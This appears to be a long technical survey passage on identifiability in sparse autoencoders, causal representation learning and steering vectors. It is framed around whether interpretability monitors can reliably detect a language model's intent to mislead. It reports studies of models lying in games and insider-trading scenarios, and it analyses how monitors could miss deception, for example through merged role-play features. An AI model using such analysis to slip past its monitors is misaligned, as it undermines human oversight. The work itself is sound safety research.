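A developer who cannot vary the context can still assume that the latent variables are sparse, which requires only activations from ordinary text. The word covers two different assumptions. Either each latent variable affects only a few of the observed numbers, or only a few latent variables are active in any one activation, however many numbers each of them affects. (A related assumption, that few latent variables change between paired examples, requires the pairs.)

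### Few observations per latent variable

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) calls the first assumption structural sparsity. It keeps the classical setting of independent latent variables, an unknown invertible mixing function and no contexts. A latent variable is linked to an observation if changing the variable can change the observation. Structural sparsity requires each latent variable to be the only one linked to every observation in some set. For example, intent and role-play may both affect x₁, and intent and topic may both affect x₄, as long as intent is the only variable that affects both x₁ and x₄. If the developer chooses a model that fits the data and has no more links than the true one, the theorem guarantees elementwise recovery under some technical conditions.

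This works because remixing usually adds links. If x₁ depends only on intent and x₂ only on role-play, there are two links. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent variables, each observation depends on both, so there are four. The argument also applies to Gaussian latent variables, for which independence can't rule out rotations. The argument fails for the earlier example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁. The true mixing has three links, and so does the rotated version, because x₁ is a multiple of the first rotated variable. The condition excludes this case because the only observation that depends on role-play also depends on intent.

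The theorem relies more than it appears to on its assumption about the derivatives of the mixing functions, which Zheng and colleagues describe as almost always satisfied. Suppose there are three latent variables and each pair of them shares one observation. This arrangement satisfies structural sparsity with six links. Darmois's construction gives another solution, in which x₁ depends on one latent variable, x₂ on two and x₃ on all three, and it also has six links. Counting links therefore can't rule out Darmois's solution, and the theorem can exclude it only through the assumption about derivatives.

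Structural sparsity is implausible for activations because a concept's direction usually has some weight on most entries of the activation. The theorem also requires as many observations as latent variables.

### Few latent variables at a time

Dictionary learning and SAEs rely on the second assumption, that x = Dz, where at most k entries of the code z are nonzero. A concept may affect every entry of the activation, provided it is absent from most activations. Sparsity is plausible for language, since a conversation about a failed backup rarely involves jazz or tax law. There can be more atoms (columns of D) than dimensions, and the latent variables don't have to be independent.

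For example, suppose k = 2. Activations that involve intent and role-play lie in the plane spanned by those two atoms, and activations that involve intent and topic lie in another plane. The planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of intent. With enough different combinations, the data determine every atom up to order and sign. This amounts to elementwise recovery if each activation also has only one sparse code.

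The codes can be ambiguous when atoms are too similar or too many of them share a small space. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (1, 1) is either the sum of the first two or 1.41 times the third. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with a limited number of nonzero entries. In other words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length, so any small group of atoms is close to perpendicular. For two atoms of length one, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their cosine, which is 0 at a right angle and 0.5 at 60 degrees.

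Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k active atoms, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds with δ below 1 for all vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries, the first inequality implies ‖z − z′‖ = 0, so the codes are the same.

Nobody can directly check whether a realistic dictionary guarantees unique recovery. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, they would have to test about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms for linear independence.

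### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

In their work on SAEs, Nelson and colleagues replace the property with a weaker one that they can estimate. It requires the inequality only for sets of atoms formed by drawing two activations at random and combining their active atoms.

They also prove that two training runs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree on the codes. A small version of their construction has four atoms in a plane:

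a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (2, 1)/√5, d = (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (1, 1) equals a + b and also 0.75c + 0.75d (rounded). If negative entries are allowed, every point in the plane has one code that uses a and b and another that uses c and d. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary, reconstruct every activation equally well and never activate the same atom. A monitor that raises an alarm when a is active would work with one encoder but never raise an alarm with the other. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it does not show that SAEs tend to learn them.

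For near-uniqueness, both SAEs must reconstruct the activations with little error and satisfy the weaker isometry property. In addition, no two atoms can always appear together, and the strengths of the active atoms must not stay in fixed ratios. Under these conditions, the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

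The stability test compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The standard TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code. AbsTopK also allows negative entries, iSAE adds a penalty that pushes co-occurring atoms apart, and iSAE-ME computes the code in several steps. The overlap in the table is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries.

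| Design | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity of dictionaries, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

With 40 active atoms, an overlap of 0.40 means that the runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. On synthetic data from a known dictionary, iSAE-ME recovered almost identical codes in every run. On Pythia it had the best reconstruction but the least stable codes, and the most stable design was AbsTopK without the penalty suggested by the theory. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in a different solution in each run. They also warn that their guarantee covers only the distribution the SAE was trained on, which is a problem for a monitor that learns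 its features from web text and is then used on the activations of a working agent.

### When deception always comes with role-play

The condition that no two atoms always occur together is the one most likely to fail for deception. Let a₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for deception and a₂ = (0, 1) the direction for role-play. Suppose the two always occur together and equally strongly in the training data, so the relevant activations are all (1, 1). An SAE can represent them with a₁ and a₂, or with a single merged atom m = (0.71, 0.71). Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the code's entries, is 2 for the separate atoms and 1.41 for the merged one, so training favours the merged atom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features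 that always co-occur.

Adding examples of honest role-play does not solve the problem, as a comparison of two dictionaries shows.

| Example | Activation | Penalty with a₁ and a₂ | Penalty with m and a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive role-play | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Honest role-play | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Plain lie | (1, 0) | 1 | No exact code |

If the data contain only the first two kinds of example, the dictionary with m still has the lower sparsity penalty. The merged atom m is active exactly when the model deceives in these examples, so a monitor that reads m would pass every test on similar data. A plain lie outside fiction would activate m only about half as strongly, and the monitor might miss it.

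Plain lies separate the two directions if they are common enough, because m and a₂ could reproduce them only with a negative entry for role-play, which most SAEs do not allow. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the dictionary with m has the lower total loss until plain lies are about 12% as common as deceptive role-play.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general condition that explains this behaviour. Under the usual penalty, an optimal feature never turns on only while another one is active. If deception occurs only within role-play, the SAE will therefore not keep a general role-play atom and add a deception atom. Dorrell also shows that as dictionaries grow, they divide the data more finely, until each direction in the data has its own atom. An SAE with room for a third atom would use a₁, a₂ and m, since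 this gives the lowest penalty for all three kinds of example. A monitor that reads only a₁ would then catch plain lies but miss every deceptive role-play, even though the dictionary contains the right direction.

### Do independent runs find the same features?

The most direct evidence on uniqueness comes from training the same SAE several times. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, keeping the data and its order the same. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. The overlap was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. Across nine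 Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label is poor evidence that a feature has been uniquely recovered. One unshared feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

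Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on activations from one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones), and their descriptions more often mentioned superficial patterns such as parts of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions.

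Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned roughly the same subspace each time. This resembles blockwise recovery, but knowing the block would be of limited use to a monitor because its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole activation space.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on samples of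 different sizes converge on the same features as data grow, but only under the assumptions that the features are identifiable and that training reaches the optimum.

### Common atoms and rare ones

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that these differences between runs are compatible with a unique set of true features. They assume that each activation is exactly a sparse combination of at most K atoms from a large set of M, and that the atoms satisfy the lower half of the isometry property. If every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other well-behaved dictionary with at most M atoms can match the data exactly using at most K at once. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms would need at least 2K active atoms for some inputs.

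An actual SAE has fewer than M features and only approximates the data. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m features that comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the right K and that no atom occurs only in the company of another. The reason it works is that merged atoms are inefficient when their parts also occur separately. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a further word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

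The theorem predicts that different SAEs share the common atoms, while the rest of each dictionary can vary. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components (the directions along which data vary most). Some features that looked like arbitrary mixtures in small SAEs also split into separate features in large ones. For example, one feature in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate features for each.

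These results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because the percentages have different denominators. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of the large dictionary could change from seed to seed without affecting the 70% figure. The theory also explains why overlap falls in larger SAEs, since their additional features represent rarer atoms. Paulo and Belrose's data fit the theory only loosely. The most frequently active features tended to be shared, but many unshared features were active more often than features found in all nine runs.

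The theorem guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, so an SAE four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that the bound is much too conservative.

Whether the guarantee helps a deception monitor depends on how common the model's intent to mislead is in the SAE's training data. Suppose atoms outside the m most common ones appear in 1% of texts, so T(m) = 0.01. With C = 1, the guarantee would cover only atoms active in at least 1% of texts. The model's intent to mislead is probably much rarer than that in ordinary training text. A developer could make it more common by training the SAE on transcripts in which models often deceive, as long as these include plain lies as well as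 role-play.

It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the activations that monitors read. Peng and colleagues propose testing a language model's internal activations next. An embedding model can be expected to represent that a text is about deception, but it doesn't generate replies, so it has no intent of its own to mislead.

### Features labelled as deception

Public SAEs already contain features with labels related to deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested several of them with a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models in the study lied at least once. In public SAEs for Gemma 2, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in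 interactions was reliably active, which is unsurprising because the game involves secret roles.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, and the model kept lying. The same method did stop it from mentioning bananas, which makes it less likely that the steering tool was simply too weak. The team ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and calls its findings preliminary.

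In a separate test with insider-trading prompts, SAE codes differed between responses that made the illegal trade and responses that refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". These labels describe what a trade order looks like, so the features would presumably be active for a legal trade too.

A classifier could still combine many SAE features into a useful score. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained deception probes on SAE codes and on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B, and found in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that the two performed similarly. If the SAE had isolated deception in a few features, one might expect the probes trained on its codes to do better, at least on kinds of lies they had not seen. Their similar performance is only weak evidence against such features, since a probe on the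 original activations may find the same direction by itself.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) looks for features that cause deception using transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE. Each layer of a transformer contains a block, called an MLP, that reads the activation at one token and computes an update to it. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to reproduce the block's output from the block's input through a sparse code. Researchers can therefore replace the block with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers. This shows what a feature does in the computation, but the training still rewards sparse reconstruction, so a transcoder, like an SAE, can merge features that always occur together.

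Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 100 prompts in which the system message contained a random code word and said, for example, that it "needs to stay hidden". The user then asked for the word. They counted a response as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. Starting from tokens such as "hidden" and "private", they traced connections through the network and kept features that seemed related to concealment and flipped the model's response when strengthened or weakened. The resulting list has 112 entries, some of them duplicates. One feature in layer 8 appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

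Reversing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Reversing only two features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", reproduced the full effect of reversing all ten, while other pairs from the top ten reproduced 46% of it on average.

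This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model keeps a secret, although Lim and colleagues guaranteed part of the effect by selecting the features through steering on such prompts. It is not evidence that the features represent an intention to deceive. Every prompt told the model to keep something secret, so weakening the concept of secrecy may have made the model lose track of the instruction. The unwanted effect of strengthening the features is also hard to explain if they represent a decision to deceive, unless such strong steering disrupts the model in other ways.

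Most of the 112 labels name subject matter. Only two mention deception, while dozens are variants of "secret", "hidden" or "privacy". "Obscuring information" sounds more like an intention, but a news report about a cover-up could also activate that feature. The experiment's definition of deception is also too broad, because it counts a model that answers "I'm not allowed to tell you the word" as deceptive, although that answer causes no false belief.

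A few more prompts could help distinguish the two readings. A feature for intent to mislead should be inactive when an agent openly declines to give out a password or summarises an article about state secrets. It should be active when the agent with the failed backup says "It started at two, right on schedule", which doesn't mention secrecy.

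## Recovery from interventions and paired examples

The theorems on changes in context assume that the latent variables are independent within each context. This assumption is doubtful for intent to mislead, which probably depends on other things the model represents, such as the stakes of the conversation. Causal representation learning drops the assumption, and its goal is to recover both the latent variables and a graph of which ones influence which.

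*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from genetics. Researchers disrupt one gene at a time and measure the activity of many genes in each cell. The latent variables could be gene programs, groups of genes that become active together. Disrupting each gene produces a new data set in which, ideally, one program behaves differently.

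Such a change to a latent variable is called an intervention. A perfect intervention sets the variable independently of its causes, for example by drawing its value at random. A soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on its causes.

### Two variables and one intervention

Let s₁ be the stakes of a conversation as the model represents them, and s₂ its intent to mislead. Suppose that higher stakes increase intent:

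s₂ = 2s₁ + ε₂

where ε₂ is the part of intent that has nothing to do with the stakes. Suppose also that the activation is the linear mixture

x = s₁·(1, 2) + s₂·(1, −1).

The developer knows none of these numbers. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

x = s₁·(3, 0) + ε₂·(1, −1).

Since s₁ and ε₂ are independent, linear ICA can find the directions (3, 0) and (1, −1), provided at most one of the two variables is Gaussian. But the variables it returns are the stakes and ε₂, not intent.

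Now suppose that the developer can intervene perfectly on intent, replacing it with random values unrelated to the stakes. The activations become

x = s₁·(1, 2) + s₂·(1, −1).

One direction is still (1, −1), but the other has changed from (3, 0) to (1, 2). ICA doesn't determine the scale of the directions, so the developer has to fix it, for example by giving s₁ a variance of one in both data sets. The old direction minus the new one is (2, −2), which is twice (1, −1), so the stakes influence intent with a strength of 2. The developer can compute intent as (2x₁ − x₂)/3, which cancels the stakes' direct effect on the activations.

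*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) writes the general case as

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = F(I − Λ⁽ᵏ⁾)⁻¹.

The columns of F are the directions of the latent variables, Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ lists their influences on one another in context k, and A⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the directions that ICA finds in that context. With one perfect intervention on each latent variable, F and the influences have a unique solution. In the example, intervening only on the stakes would not be enough, because it would change how much the stakes vary but leave both directions unchanged.

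A soft intervention on intent gives a weaker result. Suppose it reduces the influence of the stakes on intent from 2 to 1, which changes the direction (3, 0) to (2, 1). The developer can tell that the influence fell by 1, but not its starting value. If it fell from 0 to −1 instead, then (3, 0) would be the direction of the stakes, and the variable the developer calls intent would be s₂ − 2s₁. This version fits both data sets as well as the true one.

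The two versions lead to different monitors. For a conversation with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the activation is (3, 0). The correct readout gives an intent of 2, and the rival readout, −x₂, gives 0. A monitor based on the rival would miss any agent that misleads exactly as much as one would expect from the stakes.

### What the main theorems guarantee

The example follows a pattern that Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, proved for linear mixing and linear influences. One intervention on each latent variable is sufficient for recovery, but if even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) extends the result to nonlinear mixing, but still assumes linear influences and Gaussian noise. *Nonparametric Identifiability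 of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) drops both assumptions but requires more interventions. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove what can still be recovered with soft interventions.

| Theorem | Mixing | Influences among latent variables | Interventions | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
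| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft intervention per variable | Each variable can include its direct and indirect causes |
| *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* | Nonlinear | Linear, with Gaussian noise | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
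| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Nonlinear | Any smooth form | Two perfect interventions per variable | Order and a one-variable transformation |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, with added Gaussian noise | Soft, possibly on several variables at once | Each variable can include some of its direct causes |

Log ratios show why the nonparametric theorem needs two interventions per variable. As with changes in context, comparing the density of x in two contexts removes the unknown Jacobian. If one context is ordinary data and the other has a perfect intervention on intent, what remains is

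log p′(s₂) − log p(s₂ | s₁),

which still depends on the stakes. In the linear Gaussian case this is a quadratic function, and its simple form helps to separate the variables. Without that form, a second perfect intervention on intent, with a different distribution p″, solves the problem. The log ratio between the two interventions is log p′(s₂) − log p″(s₂), which depends on intent alone. But the developer has to know that both interventions acted on the same variable. As Ng and colleagues point out, this amounts to knowing the target of every intervention, apart from the order of the variables. (When there are only two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each can be enough.)

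Soft interventions, in the last row of the table, are the more realistic kind. In the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a recovered variable can include a direct cause only if that cause also directly influences everything the variable influences. Suppose the stakes directly influence intent, and intent makes an answer vaguer, but the stakes have no direct effect on vagueness. The recovered variable for intent then can't include the stakes. But if intent influences no other latent variable, all its direct causes meet the condition, and the recovered variable can include every one of them. Whether soft interventions can isolate intent therefore depends on which later variables the developer includes in the latent model.

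The theorem also requires many contexts. For four latent variables that are all directly connected, one of its two conditions requires 15 contexts that differ in sufficiently varied ways, and the other requires more.

All these theorems except the one on higher-order cumulants require at least as many observed dimensions as latent variables. The cumulant theorem allows more latent variables, but then it requires non-Gaussian noise. In that case, the covariances of the data are not enough for recovery, even with a perfect intervention on every variable.

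### Can anyone change intent alone?

A developer can try to intervene on a model's intent by telling it to lie, but the model also represents the instruction itself, and the instruction can change the model's tone, the role it plays and the facts it mentions. Adding the instruction at random, by tossing a coin before each conversation, would be a perfect intervention on the instruction but not on intent, because the model could still refuse to lie when the stakes are high.

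If intent influences tone, changing intent should change tone too, so a change in tone doesn't by itself show that the intervention went wrong. The change is a problem only if the instruction also affects tone directly. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to know part of the graph that the method is supposed to recover.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) describe the same difficulty in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, using a study of smoking. Participants who take up smoking for a week will also take smoking breaks and carry a lighter, so the researchers cannot change smoking and keep everything else fixed. They would not want to, since they want to see what happens to heart health. But if the participants also started to exercise, the study would no longer measure the effect of smoking. People can usually agree that exercise spoils the study,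 but there is no similar agreement about what a prompt may change while still counting as an intervention on intent.

Changing the causes of intent is more realistic. Shkolnikov did this by varying whether the manager already knew about the insider trading. Like the other changes of context, this can shift several latent variables at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several variables together, but only if the mixing is linear and the interventions are perfect. Ng and colleagues' theorem allows soft interventions and seems to fit prompts best, though it may leave intent mixed with its causes.

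Nobody appears to have shown that a particular procedure changes a language model's intent to mislead and no other variable except through intent.

### Pairs that differ in several ways

Paired examples need less control. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ in a few respects, without knowing which, such as a question with two different answers. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, train what they call a sparse shift autoencoder on the differences between paired activations. If the activation is a linear mixture x = As, then

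x̃ − x = A(s̃ − s).

Variables that stay the same within each pair cancel out when one activation is subtracted from the other. Recovery can therefore work even if the model represents far more variables than its activations have dimensions, as long as the variables that change within pairs have linearly independent directions.

The autoencoder consists of an encoder r and a decoder q, both linear apart from a constant shift. Writing δ for the difference x̃ − x, training minimises

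the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in r(δ) below a limit β. (In practice the method limits the sum of their absolute values.) Without the limit, the method recovers the changes only up to an invertible matrix. With β set to the true average number of changes, it recovers each variable's change separately, up to order and scale.

This guarantee needs two further assumptions about the pairs. For any two variables, some pairs must change the first but not the second, and others must change the second but not the first. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The variables don't have to be statistically independent, and a pair can change all of them except one.

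The requirement that changes have continuous sizes matters for deception. Suppose intent and role-play, with directions a₁ and a₂, are each either present or absent, so every change has size one. An autoencoder could then use a₁ and the merged direction a₁ + a₂ instead of a₁ and a₂.

| What changes in the pair | Entries needed with a₁ and a₂ | Entries needed with a₁ and a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intent only | 1 | 1 |
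| Role-play only | 1 | 2 |
| Both, by the same amount | 2 | 1 |

If more pairs change both intent and role-play than change role-play alone, the merged direction gives the sparser code. The entry for a₁ in that code is intent minus role-play, so a monitor reading it would detect no change when a model began a deceptive role-play. When the sizes of the two changes vary independently, a pair that changes both almost always needs two entries with or without the merged direction, so the merged direction loses its advantage.

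Joshi and colleagues tested the method on last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The largest data set contained pairs of phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with each pair differing in up to three of 135 concepts. They trained the autoencoder several times and measured how closely the recovered directions correlated across runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for an autoencoder without the sparsity limit. This is good evidence that the limit makes the solutions more reproducible, but not that they are correct.

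Joshi and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and paired the right answer to each question with a wrong one. Agreement between runs was 0.95, compared with 0.88 without the limit. But truthfulness was by design the only concept that changed, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can separate it from anything else. A wrong answer also doesn't have to involve any intent to mislead. They evaluated the resulting directions by adding them to activations and comparing the results with the activations of the target text. They left tests on generated text to future work.

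### Pairs found through the model's behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, presents a method that searches for suitable pairs automatically. The method sorts inputs into classes by the model's behaviour. In one example, a model predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. The prediction is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on gender. Two latent variables, occupation and gender, explain the four resulting classes of behaviour.

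The method makes two assumptions:

- The probability of each class c is proportional to exp(w_c·s), where w_c is a vector of weights for that class.
- For every latent variable, there are two classes for which changing this variable, and no other single one, can turn the first behaviour into the second.

Training then has two parts. In the first, a small network learns a few features of the activation that predict the class. The second, run at the same time, searches for inputs from different classes whose features differ in only one entry, and penalises the network if it finds none. The first assumption gives recovery up to a linear map and a shift, and both assumptions together give elementwise recovery up to order and scale. The second part of training also relies on the data containing inputs that differ in only one latent variable.

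Goyal and colleagues tested this with real biographies, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and behaviour labels that they generated from occupation and gender. On a scale where 1 means that each feature captures a single factor, the method scored 0.86. A baseline that learned to predict the class and reconstruct its input, without looking for such pairs, scored 0.05. Public SAEs scored at most 0.49 when the researchers chose the two features that best predicted the class, and at most 0.76 when they used the true factors to choose the features. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the SAEs were trained without behaviour labels and the labels fitted the new method's assumptions exactly.

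In a case study of refusals, Llama provided the labels. The method arranged harmful, harmless and borderline prompts along two axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second assumption here. The neat axes are weak evidence for it, because the training objective rewards differences along a single axis even if the true variables don't change that way.

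For deception, the developer would need more than two classes of behaviour. With only "misleads" and "answers honestly", there is one pair of classes, so the second assumption allows only one latent variable, which could be anything that separates the two classes. Adding classes such as open refusal and harmless fiction might separate intent from role-play, but somebody would first have to decide which answers were misleading.

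### Editing activations

Researchers also often use "intervention" to mean editing a model's activations directly. Such an edit replaces an activation x with x + αv, for some vector v and strength α, without changing the text or the earlier layers. In the theorems, an intervention instead changes a latent variable s, and the model then produces a new activation x = f(s).

An edit can imitate an intervention if the developer already knows the right direction. In the earlier example, adding (1, −1) changes the activation as much as raising intent by one would, and in the same direction. Adding (3, 0) is equivalent to raising the stakes by one and intent by two. Other edits might produce activations that no text would cause. Because the developer chose the change, the edited layer provides no new information about f. Any new information must come from the effects on later layers and on the output.

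A common way to choose v is to average the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones. Adding this steering vector often changes the model's behaviour in the expected direction, and it is tempting to conclude that v is the model's representation of truthfulness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. For small α, the effect on the model's logits (the scores that determine the next-token probabilities) is approximately linear:

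logits(x + αv) ≈ logits(x) + αJv.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Suppose some vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, which means that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β,

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and only one column per dimension, so its null space may contain only zero. At the last layer, the diversity condition for next-token prediction rules out such a vector. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to be in the null space for all of them. The weaker claim that many directions have little effect on the output is more plausible. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as α grows.

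### Experiments on steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random perpendicular unit vector to each steering vector and used pretrained classifiers to score the outputs for 100 test prompts. Averaged over ten random vectors, the scores with and without the addition differed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the trait and model. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.11 with samples of this size, so the additions had little or no detectable effect on the scores.

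This supports the weaker claim only moderately. The original vectors were plain averages of differences, so they may have been much longer than the vectors added to them. The scores would also agree if the steering vectors themselves had little effect. Such a weak effect may explain the most striking result: two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but led to similar scores. In another test, the difference for truthfulness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to a noisy classifier.

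Their measurements of the logits are evidence against a large null space, because adding a vector in the null space would move the logits by roughly zero. This time the perpendicular vectors were as long as the steering vectors. For truthfulness, adding a perpendicular vector moved Qwen's logits by 118 units, compared with 113 for the steering vector. For Llama, the shifts were 121 and 206 units.

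Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were 27% to 53% smaller than those from a random vector. But the random vector replaced the steering vector instead of being added to it, which puts the two edited activations about 1.41 times as far apart as adding it would. If every direction affected the logits equally, these shifts would therefore be about 0.71 times as large as those from the random vector. For Qwen, they were 0.67 to 0.73 times as large.

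They also estimate that around 90% of the activation space has no effect on the output, but they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how they influence the logits. Besides, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused regardless of their effect.

The argument about steering has little bearing on monitors, because it compares effects on the output. If the output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 0) has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 5). As probe directions, however, the two vectors give different scores to every activation whose second coordinate isn't zero. Two probes agree on all the data only if the activations never vary along the difference between the probes' directions. The estimate from 200 prompts is therefore more relevant to probes than to steering, although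 a larger sample might reveal variation in many more directions.

### Predicting the effects of new actions

Suppose a developer recovers a variable by one of these methods, calls it intent to mislead, and uses it to predict what will happen if a new training method reduces intent. Jørgensen and colleagues show that even a variable recovered up to order and a one-variable transformation may not support such predictions.

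They illustrate how a causal model can fail with total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified example, each unit of LDL raises a score for heart disease by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. If the two vary independently and equally in the population, people with one more unit of total cholesterol score 0.5 higher on average. A causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease would describe this average correctly, but would wrongly predict that any action raising total cholesterol by one unit raises the score by 0.5. An action that raises LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, and one that raises HDL by one unit lowers it by 1.

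A recovered variable called "intent" might also combine two mechanisms, if the model has one for following orders to deceive and another for misleading people on its own initiative. A training method that weakens the first mechanism would lower the variable's value, but it might not make the model more likely to admit a failed backup that nobody told it to hide.

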